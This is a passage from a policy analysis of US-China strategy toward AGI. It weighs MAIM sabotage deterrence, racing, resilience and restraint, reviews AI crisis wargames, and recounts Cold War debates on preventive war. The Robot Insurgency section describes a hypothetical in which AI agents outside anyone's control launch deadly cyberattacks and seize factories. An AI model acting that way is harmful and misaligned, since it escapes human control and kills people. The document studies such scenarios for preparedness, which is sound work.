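| What the offender loses | Its cities | An AI project, or some months of work |
| If the offender moves fast | Retaliation is still possible | It may be too late to respond |

A little arithmetic shows why these differences matter. Suppose that a country gains V if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses D if a rival stops it. Let q be the chance that the rival notices in time and manages to stop it. The bid is unattractive only if q × D is larger than (1 − q) × V, which means that

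q > V / (V + D)

If V is 100 and D is 1,000, as it might be for nuclear retaliation, a 10 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter. If D is 20, because the country would lose one data center and some time to sabotage, the chance has to be above 83 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a threat of modest damage has to be much more reliable than a threat of annihilation to deter.

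Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that MAIM could be that reliable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recounts their argument that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that MAIM does not depend on mass bombing, since their list of methods begins with covert operations that spoil a training run. Threats of such sabotage are more believable because it is less likely to start a war, but it also does less damage, and the victim can repair it. A saboteur who raises D by threatening something worse also makes the threat less believable.

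The RAND analysts also doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to act. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. In a table, they classify preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a manageable technical task, but defining thresholds, signaling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems. They propose that governments tell each other clearly what steps they would take to escalate, and in what order, and let each other see more of what happens inside data centers. This would help, but it requires a good deal of cooperation between countries that are threatening to sabotage each other. If Beijing and Washington could agree on that much transparency, they might also be able to verify limits on AI, and would then have less need to threaten sabotage.

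The threat of sabotage could also encourage a country to hurry and hide its work, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it might be able to block the strike. A rival that anticipated this would want to strike earlier, on weaker evidence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and colleagues would place data centers far from cities so that an attack killed fewer people, but this would also make an attack easier to order.

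Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, the nuclear peace lasted because neither superpower could gain by striking first, and each could still retaliate after an attack. MAIM depends on both sides being able and willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM only potentially stable and say it needs care, so the disagreement is partly about whether their suggested precautions would be enough.

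Oscar Delaney argues in his paper for IAPS that a one-week lead need not bring supremacy. This also counts against MAIM, because a country that expects to catch up has less reason to risk a war.

MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a policy. A country that openly tried to dominate the world through AI could well provoke sabotage, and several of the formal models predict this. But this doesn't mean the United States would be safer if it promised to carry out such sabotage itself.

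### Racing faster

Schmidt is also connected to a less coercive proposal, which is to reach AGI before China does. He founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that continues the work of the AI commission. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), published in January as Trump returned to office, argues for American leadership in AGI. Its sources on China include the 2017 national plan, the website of a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and a news report on a DeepSeek model released the previous month. Two months before the memo, the U.S.-China commission had asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

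Racing does not involve attacking anyone, and many of the measures it needs, such as more electricity and chip factories, would be useful even if AGI never came. But people usually want to race because they believe that coming first matters enormously. While the United States leads, that belief supports spending on data centers. If intelligence agencies reported that China was about to win, the same belief would become an argument for stopping China, and supporters of racing who don't favor coercion today might then find it attractive.

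A second objection, which follows from MAIM, is that a country openly trying to win outright invites sabotage from the one it is leaving behind. Schmidt's two positions are compatible if the United States can stay ahead without seeking a monopoly, and competitiveness is one of the three parts of the strategy he wrote with Hendrycks and Wang. But Chinese leaders would have to be able to distinguish an attempt to stay ahead from an attempt to gain a monopoly. *The Manhattan Trap* made a similar argument and concluded that racing defeats its own purpose.

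National security professionals are less enthusiastic about racing regardless of the risk than the memos might suggest. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, surveyed experts who included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That majority includes anyone who thought the risk was just acceptable. The survey was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The result is still some evidence that people with this background do not regard losing the race as the only danger.

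### Riding out a breakthrough

In April 2026, David Frelinger and Mueller, one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, published AGI Rideout, a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster no matter who gets to AGI first. It leaves out the features of MAIM that Mueller had criticized, and it does not try to slow anyone down. It calls for tougher AI infrastructure, counters to AI-enabled weapons, and keeping as many options as possible open for later leaders.

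Rideout still relies on deterrence. Washington would try to convince Beijing that attacking with AI-enabled weapons would not work, whereas under MAIM it would threaten China's AI projects to stop China from making a bid for dominance. Rideout's approach resembles the deterrence by denial that Work wanted from the Third Offset. It does not require Washington to know exactly when China is about to reach AGI, which is the information that MAIM and a preventive strike most depend on.

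Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best known were missile submarines and hardened silos, which could survive a surprise attack. A country that knew its forces would survive did not have to fire at the first alarming report. By the same reasoning, a president who knew that American networks and laboratories could survive a Chinese attack would be under less pressure to act on an uncertain report about Chinese AGI.

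*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog's review of the strategy, lists assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller think a sensible government should not rely on all at once. These include the assumptions that AGI will bring its advantages quickly, that the winner will keep a lasting monopoly, that rivals will not attack to prevent this, and that society will cope with the disruption. The second and third are in tension, because the more lasting the monopoly looks, the more reason a rival has to attack before it begins.

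Frelinger and Mueller's approach is reasonable, even though some breakthroughs might be impossible to withstand. Nobody can design a defense against a wonder weapon whose nature is unknown. If China's first AGI could quietly disable American command networks, for example, hardening data centers would not prevent it. But an attack on China would not reliably prevent such a weapon either, and better defenses would also help against criminals, terrorists and AI systems that nobody controls.

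Rideout and MAIM also conflict directly. MAIM works only if data centers stay vulnerable, so that each country can stop the other's bid for dominance. If the United States hardened and dispersed its data centers, China would lose that ability and might think Washington was preparing to race without fear of punishment. Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with missile defenses and signed a treaty in 1972 to limit them. An American resilience program would alarm Beijing less if Washington made clear that it was not also trying to dominate China, an assurance Mazarr has tried to supply.

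### Restraint and assurance

Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine, be more open about its own position and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like attempts to subjugate others. The two governments could also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

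Mazarr accepts that promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Mazarr therefore adds three things that do not depend on trust:

- intelligence on AI programs in China and elsewhere, which he expects to become more important than reports on foreign armies;
- continued investment in American AI, so that the United States never falls decisively behind;
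- resilience, including dispersed data centers, better cybersecurity, training for the public and practice in operating when systems fail.

Mazarr's proposal centers on resilience. He wants any attacker to expect that the United States would survive and could retaliate with a range of tools. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps. He thinks it will come to some fields much earlier than others, and that even a very capable system will need years to turn discoveries into products, because people have to validate the discoveries and build the factories. If so, there would be no single moment when one country gained complete control. He expects smaller, more numerous dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Most of these would not come from a rival great power,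 so bombing China would do nothing to stop them.

Mazarr acknowledges that leaders could see it differently, and that their perceptions matter as much as the facts. He finds little sign of panic so far. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This fits Stokes's reading of Chinese policy and the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash estimate.

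But the calm could result from the American lead. Mazarr relies on continued investment to prevent a decisive Chinese advantage, which he considers highly unlikely. He concedes that everything could change if a single threshold forced either country to confront strategic defeat. His plan is therefore least developed for the case that worries the defense establishment, in which the investment has failed and China's lead is growing. Washington would still have its resilience and ability to retaliate, which might well be enough, but a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep.

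Stokes's exercise would also make the promise harder to believe. Armed forces often plan for things that their governments do not intend to do, so the US could make the promise sincerely and still run the exercise. But if Beijing learned that American officials were rehearsing how to stop Chinese AGI just after promising not to, it would probably conclude that the US still intended to stop it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson goes further toward agreement and proposes détente based on AI arms control. Détente was the easing of tensions in the 1970s, when Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals while remaining rivals. Ferguson sees little sign of such an agreement on AI, and describes the races among companies and between the two superpowers as barely controlled. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what a model can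 do than to count missiles in silos under a nuclear treaty. Still, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

### How common support for coercion is

Support for coercion depends greatly on the kind of coercion. Calls for a strike are on the fringe. Stokes wants the government to consider one, and Hendrycks and colleagues include strikes among the threats that might deter a bid for dominance, but none of them recommends attacking China now. The best-known public call to bomb data centers came from outside the defense establishment. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wanted to enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous training against any country that broke it.

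Preparing or threatening sabotage is a minority but respectable position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for it openly, Stokes wants to examine it, and Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten "security actions" in extreme cases. RAND's critics of MAIM reject it. Even people who worry about wonder weapons do not always favor coercion. Joel Predd helped introduce the term, but in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), he, Baker and colleagues call for a global security architecture that would keep relations among rivals stable enough for people and AI to coexist.

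A common proposal is to deny China technology. Stokes wants to keep American resources and technology from aiding Chinese AI, and CSET's analysts and McGuire favor restricting China's access to American computing power. Two other CNAS analysts, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, would also restrict the machines China needs to make its own chips. These measures are coercive too, but they are much less likely to start a war than an attack on a laboratory.

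These papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors. Mueller helped write both the critique of MAIM and the Rideout strategy, and Mazarr wrote with him before proposing his own plan, so RAND's papers are not independent endorsements of restraint. MAIM has few open advocates, but Schmidt's support gives it a better chance of reaching a president because he led the government's AI commission.

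Timing matters at least as much, because hardening a power grid, dispersing data centers or building trust with Beijing takes years, while a president can order a cyberattack in a day if the armed forces have prepared one. If Washington puts off the slower measures until China seems about to pull ahead, even officials who prefer them may have little to offer except coercion.

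## Wargames and crisis exercises about advanced AI

Several organizations have put officials, analysts and members of Congress into invented AI crises to see what they would do. When a rival seemed to be pulling ahead, some players wanted to act aggressively against it, while others facing the same crisis wanted to reach an understanding with it. The exercises help show which beliefs separate the two groups. They are a poor guide to how often real officials would choose sabotage or an attack, because the organizers decide who plays, what threat the players face and often which options they have.

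### Games before 2025

American officials have rehearsed crises this way since the 1950s. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of games that senior officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to study military AI. Players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons and could decide how much freedom to give them. Some gave them more to signal resolve, and the machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues called their work exploratory, and it did not concern preventive attacks, which leaders order deliberately. But a president who had decided against attacking China could still end up at war through this kind of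 escalation.

Intelligence Rising, a board game about the race to build advanced AI, bears more directly on preventive action. Four teams typically play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers said this concern had been growing.

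Burdette and Demelash expect such attacks to be less likely than attacks by a state protecting its own monopoly, so the game is some evidence against their view, though not strong evidence. The developers relied on what the people who ran the sessions had noticed, and "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in 20. Teams also expect to race when they play a game about a race.

### How RAND runs its exercises

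RAND devised its Day After format in the 1990s for nuclear crises and now uses it for AGI. In the procedure described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president, and a RAND facilitator plays the national security adviser.

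An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Nobody plays China, whose moves RAND has written in advance.

RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs of the same scenario, looking for the questions the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans players thought somebody should already have written. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, and describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

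### Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots

Cyber Surprise is the RAND scenario that most resembles the crisis the defense establishment fears. In it, China suddenly fields an AI that is better at cyber operations than American AIs, and the players have to advise the president. RAND ran it six times and published the results in March 2026. According to a secondhand summary, players favored acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model. This summary deserves less weight than RAND's own reports on its other exercises.

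If the summary is right, the players wanted some of the measures that Stokes later asked officials to study, but "acquiring or disrupting" covers operations with very different risks. Stealing a copy of the model would leave China's own copy working, and American defenders could use the stolen copy to find and fix the flaws that the Chinese model would exploit. Disruption could mean blocking attacks as the model launched them, which the Pentagon's policy of defending forward already allows. It could also mean corrupting the model or wrecking the computers that run it, and a player might well support blocking attacks but reject this kind of sabotage.

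The scenario also has players assume from the start the first of the five beliefs, that the rival is close. They are told that the Chinese model works and that Washington knows it is better. A real president would more likely have test results for an older model, an intercepted conversation and a disagreement between agencies.

The Two Moonshots scenario begins earlier, when success is still in doubt. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players first read American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program meant to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its own system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

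The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They debated what was holding AI companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up American AI development without interfering with China's.

The players also argued about how the United States would be worse off if China reached the threshold first. They wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. The Pentagon has mostly neglected this question in its public strategies, but the players raised it within two hours, once they had to make a recommendation that depended on the answer.

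Players' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations between the two nuclear powers. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an "entente", or understanding, with China.

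This fits the simple test, in which an attack makes sense only if a lead would probably be decisive. But the players brought these beliefs with them, so the exercise can't show that the beliefs caused the recommendations. A player who already wanted to confront China might have justified it by arguing that the first mover would win everything. The word "counter" is also broad, since both tighter chip controls and a cyberattack would counter China's progress.

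More worryingly, Predd and colleagues report that players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures to carry it out. Those procedures are slow partly because they give lawyers, diplomats and skeptical intelligence analysts a chance to object. Bypassing the procedures would therefore remove a check on the beliefs behind the response when those beliefs mattered most.

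In the second turn, the United States is ahead if the American company is right, and the question becomes whether to protect that lead. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, Washington would be most tempted to attack at this point. In Cyber Surprise, China already has the better system. RAND changed the technology and the American position along with China's progress, so the two exercises can't show how the same people would change their advice as China moved from announcing a program to overtaking the United States.

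### Robot Insurgency and the question of blame

In Robot Insurgency, a scenario RAND ran four times in 2025, players learn of an enormous cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are now taking over factories.

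Before the players knew who was behind the attack, their advice depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they said, the attack was an act of war and required an assertive response to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks before it spread. The players noticed that they could not do all of these at once, since it would be very hard to mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its help.

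In the scenario, an AI that China did not control was responsible for the crisis, so all the players who blamed China were wrong. A president who acted on the same guess in a real crisis would threaten the government whose help the United States most needed.

Uncertainty about further attacks also made players favor more aggressive and preventive action. But they identified some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, and isolating data centers that might have been compromised. The Rideout strategy recommends much the same measures.

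Of the 50 players in the four groups, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, ten were current or former government staff, and seven were current or former government principals. One group of 11 came entirely from government. In another, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues describe what "many" or "multiple" participants thought without counting votes, so readers cannot tell whether officials and analysts gave different advice.

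### Algorithmic Stability

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that CSIS ran as an experiment in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green, a fictional country that had promised to defend a small ally, Orange, against a rival, Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS used fictional countries so that opinions about China or the United States would influence the players less.

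CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, put them in separate rooms and gave them the same information about the crisis, except that the intelligence estimate told only one group how extensively Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other group knew only that Purple had done so. The players did not know that CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate no matter what they did.

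In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in the mix of methods or in average severity, and players in both groups tried to keep the crisis from growing. The groups may have differed in how they probed Purple. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times for players who did not know. Medium-strength signals made up 36 percent of the first group's choices and 60 percent of the second's.

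In the second round, Purple's missiles hit an Orange airfield and naval base and killed about 20 people from Orange and four military advisers from Green. The players had to decide which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI were interested in confusing the systems that advised its leaders, which might slow the war down. Those who did not know about it preferred to hit Purple's weapons, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The players who knew about the AI were also wary of hitting Purple's large data hubs, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications, because civilian deaths could pull Purple further into the war. A president would face the same objection to bombing a Chinese AI data center, and it would probably be stronger, because the players already had a shooting war to justify the attack.

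The significant difference came in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's satellites, radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that escalating now would prevent a worse war later. This gives some support to Kreps's argument that not knowing what a rival has is more dangerous than the technology itself, but only in a war that has already begun, since ignorance did not make the players attack first.

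Even that result is uncertain. With about 14 players in each group, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 percent choosing a response in one group and 75 percent in the other. The lack of significant differences in the first two rounds is therefore weak evidence that ignorance had no effect. CSIS also made at least six comparisons between the groups. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant. The players in each room also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have influenced everyone there.

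CSIS acknowledges that its experiment needs more players, more variety among them and more versions of the intelligence estimate. It did not test an estimate in which Purple's AI was better than Green's or about to become so. That omission matters especially here because it means the experiment concerns a secretive rival rather than one that is pulling ahead.

### Red Kraken

On July 21, 2026, CSIS invited members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China to defend the United States against a simulated Chinese cyber campaign. In the game, which CSIS describes in *Red Kraken*, a custom AI agent of the same name played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with China quarantining Taiwan and preparing to disrupt the ports, railways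 and airports that American forces would need.

Each side distributed tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved software and information, including stolen passwords, falsified sensor readings and AI tools that plan shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

In the first of three moves, the members of Congress spread their defenses widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second, Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software that connects shippers with the military. In the third, it attacked undefended AI tools for planning shipments, corrupting the information people use to make decisions. It aimed to give China time to move against Taiwan rather than to do permanent damage.

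The rules explain part of the Chinese side's success. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the American team puts three on each of ten targets. An attacker who sees or guesses this can win five targets by putting six tokens on each. If the Americans instead put six on each of five targets, the attacker can take the other five with only three tokens each. Mathematicians call contests of this kind Colonel Blotto games. The rules are not unfair, since real defenders also have more targets than they can fully protect, but they made it very likely that the Chinese side would find a gap, however well the members of Congress played.

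Players could only allocate defenses, so the game could not show whether they would have chosen deterrence, negotiation or an attack on Chinese AI. CSIS accordingly recommends defensive measures, such as grants for ports and backups for logistics software. It also recommends that Congress work with think tanks like CSIS to test bills in such games, which would benefit CSIS.

CSIS goes too far in concluding that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. An agent trained on past Chinese operations can imitate what China has done in peacetime, when its hackers have mostly spied and prepared access for later. Any prediction of how China would use that access in a war over Taiwan is a guess, whether it comes from an AI or a human expert.

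The members of Congress would probably have worried about China's progress without the game. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Representative Michael McCaul as saying that China was "three to five months behind us". Several estimates from that summer gave the United States a longer lead. Red Kraken did not depend on China catching up, however, because the damage came from finding weak points in American logistics.

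### What the players' choices can show

Exercise designers choose the threat, and players mostly ask for measures to counter it. In Viral Uplift, another RAND exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 players in ten runs gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior German, Dutch and French officials, in which RAND used the same format but made criminal misuse of AI the threat. If the Americans in Cyber Surprise had faced criminals instead of China, they would have had no Chinese model to steal or disrupt.

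| Exercise | Sessions and players | Threat in the scenario | Who chose the rival's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Surprise | 6 sessions | A superior Chinese cyber AI | RAND, in advance |
| Two Moonshots | 6 sessions | A Chinese AGI program, then an American claim of AGI | RAND, in advance |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 sessions, 50 players | A cyberattack of unknown origin | RAND, in advance |
| Viral Uplift | 10 sessions, 119 players | An AI-generated virus | RAND, in advance |
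| Algorithmic Stability | 2 sessions, 29 players | A nuclear rival's attack on an ally | CSIS, in advance |
| Red Kraken | 1 session, House members | Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis | An AI agent |

A fixed script is very useful for research because every group faces the same crisis. But it can't show whether an aggressive move would have worked. If players in Cyber Surprise had ordered sabotage, there would have been no Chinese team to retaliate, call for talks or reveal a backup. A two-player game, such as RAND's Breakwater (2026), gives each side an opponent who can respond. Players who have suffered retaliation in one round may think differently about sabotage in the next. However, each game develops differently, so researchers need many more games to find a pattern.

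The choice of players can also influence the results. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, others who had shown an interest in AI, and some recommended by its own AI experts. This makes sense for finding good ideas, but people who have chosen to work on AI probably think it more important than the average cabinet member does, which would raise their estimates of how decisive a lead would be. They may also know more about why AI projects fail, which would lower those estimates. The exercise doesn't show which effect is larger.

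RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. That improves a workshop, but differences between groups could then come from the changes as well as from the players.

These exercises provide little evidence on whether officers favor offense more than civilians do, the point on which Sagan and Betts disagree. Several military officials played Robot Insurgency, but Smith and colleagues do not compare their advice with that of civilians. CSIS lists participants' type of national security experience among the factors that might have distorted its 2023 results. Future exercises could easily improve on this by recruiting both groups and recording their choices separately.

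Players also go home after two hours without facing real consequences, such as deaths from a strike or an election lost because they waited. This might make them bolder than officials in a real crisis, though they might also be more careful because colleagues are watching and taking notes. The officials Pauly studied were as cautious about nuclear weapons in games as their governments were in reality, which suggests that players don't become reckless just because they are in a game. But nuclear weapons were familiar and their effects well known. Players may find it easier to order a cyberattack on a data center, which seems to damage only machines.

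A wargame may have no effect on policy even when its results prove correct. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers played Sigma II, which suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March.

RAND's exercises are more useful for finding questions that nobody has prepared to answer. Players in Two Moonshots wanted to know whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and those in Robot Insurgency wanted to know who was attacking them. A government can start working on both questions now, even if the players were unrepresentative and their choices mean little. But RAND's method favors this kind of result, because its notetakers listen for capabilities that the players want or seem to need. Players who think the government already has what it needs add little to those notes.

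### An experiment on wording

None of these exercises tests whether the way officials describe a Chinese breakthrough changes what they want to do about it. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign players different descriptions of the same facts.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used this method in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programs against a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600. The first would certainly save 200, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the first. Others read that 400 people would die under the first program, which means the same thing, and only 22 percent of them chose it. Because people were assigned a version at random, the wording must have caused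 most of the difference.

In a similar experiment on AI, researchers could give every player the same test scores, estimate of China's lead and statement of how sure the intelligence agencies are. Some briefings would open by saying that China had won the race to a decisive technology, and others by saying that a Chinese laboratory had built a model that found software flaws faster than any American one. CSIS's account of Red Kraken contains a real example of a description that goes further than its source. It mentions a speech in which Xi cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, then says that China had declared its intention to "dominate the United States in the AI race". Researchers could give half the players an excerpt from the speech and the other half CSIS's interpretation of it.

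Everyone would then choose from the same list of responses, including talks, stronger defenses and waiting for more information. The order should vary at random, since people may favor whatever comes first. Offering only coercive options would spoil the experiment, and so would asking "when and how" to intervene, the question CNAS proposes to explore.

Players should answer privately before any discussion. They should also estimate how likely China is to succeed, how decisive its success would be, how well an attack would work and what its downsides would be. If the word "race" makes more people favor sabotage, these estimates would help explain why. The word might make them think that China's lead would be decisive, or it might make sabotage feel more appropriate without changing any estimate.

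The researchers should also vary some of the facts, for example by telling one group that China is a month ahead and another that it is a year ahead. They could then compare the effect of wording on people's choices with the effect of the extra 11 months. Wording would be a serious problem if its effect were as large, but not if it were a tenth as large.

This would take more people than a typical wargame. Suppose that 30 percent of players would favor sabotage after the plain briefing and 50 percent after the alarming one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 186 people, 93 for each version. If they recorded answers only after a group discussion, they would need more, because people who have spent two hours together tend to agree. With groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.2 between answers within a group, they would need about 600 people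 in 50 groups. That is a lot for one study, but RAND's first 52 runs had room for about 700 players.

Large experiments of this kind are possible. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on a wargame with 580 players. The game varied whether a team had secret access to the enemy's nuclear command network and whether its own network was vulnerable. Fear of their own vulnerability did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their secret access was more dangerous because it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

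This suggests that, for a president worried about Chinese AI, a briefing that overstates how well American sabotage would work could be more dangerous than an alarming briefing on China's progress. Schneider and colleagues studied a nuclear crisis, however, and a contest over AI might turn out differently. Researchers could test this by varying what they tell participants about China's progress and about how well an attack would work.

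## What US governments have done when a rival neared a breakthrough

No US president has attacked a major power in peacetime to stop it from getting a new weapon. But generals, civilian officials and at least one president considered it during the Cold War, and historians have since found enough of their papers to compare what they said with what they did. The record on AI is much shorter. Since 2022, Washington has restricted China's supply of chips, loosened some restrictions, tightened others, and held a few talks with Beijing.

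### Preventive war on the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Officials knew the monopoly would end, but not when. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called it a "wasting asset" in a 1988 article of that name. The longer Washington waited, the less the advantage would be worth. Van Evera found the same "better now than later" reasoning in Germany in 1914.

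Trachtenberg argues that preventive war appealed to American officials much more than most scholars had realized, and says the evidence changed his own mind. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, review a later book in which he develops the argument. Richard Betts praises his evidence but thinks he pays too little attention to the difference between preemptive and preventive war, and to why preventive war is usually a mistake. Robert Jervis cautions more generally that leaders often improvise, so a historian who assembles their scattered remarks into a strategy may find more consistency than there was.

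Many of the remarks came from airmen, who believed that no defense could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows how General Orvil Anderson turned this belief into a new definition of defense. In an official study of the bombing of Japan, Anderson wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. Destroying that force first would be self-defense. An official could use the same reasoning to call a Chinese training run an attack.

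In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini asked for a broader definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before a surprise attack. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with those paragraphs in brackets, and told him that such a large change was a political decision for him to make. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that it would require a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" before an attack occurred, in order to prevent it. Congress never passed such a law.

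The first Soviet test made the estimates more alarming. In April 1950, Kenney (1950), the general who ran the Air Force's schools, wrote to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the service's chief of staff, that the Soviets might have as many as 300 bombs by mid-1952. He admitted that the number might be much lower, but insisted on planning for 300 because Americans had underestimated Japan before the Second World War. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1952 at about 50 bombs.

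The argument became public that summer, soon after the Korean War began. On August 25 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. According to *What are we waiting for*, a history of the controversy, he compared this with the American Revolution, whose leaders he called "aggressors for freedom". The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

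Vandenberg removed Anderson. Time reported that Anderson's next command was a wing in Wichita Falls, Texas, that trained aircraft mechanics. Matthews stayed in office for almost another year and then became ambassador to Ireland. Anderson's removal is good evidence that the Air Force would not let a general campaign for preventive war. It is weaker evidence that his colleagues disagreed with him, because he had lectured officers on similar ideas since 1947 without losing his post.

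Some officers disagreed. General Matthew Ridgway, who became the Army's chief of staff in 1953, thought starting such a war would prove the country's "complete and utter moral bankruptcy", according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Army Looks to the Future*.

Civilian strategists also rejected preventive war for more practical reasons. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of April 1950, listed war as one of four possible courses. Paul Nitze's team at the State Department, which drafted it, doubted that an atomic attack would make Moscow surrender, and expected the Soviet army to be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia afterwards. They also thought most Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. They recommended a rapid military buildup instead, even though they believed Moscow wanted to dominate the world and regarded early negotiations largely as a tactic for winning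 public support.

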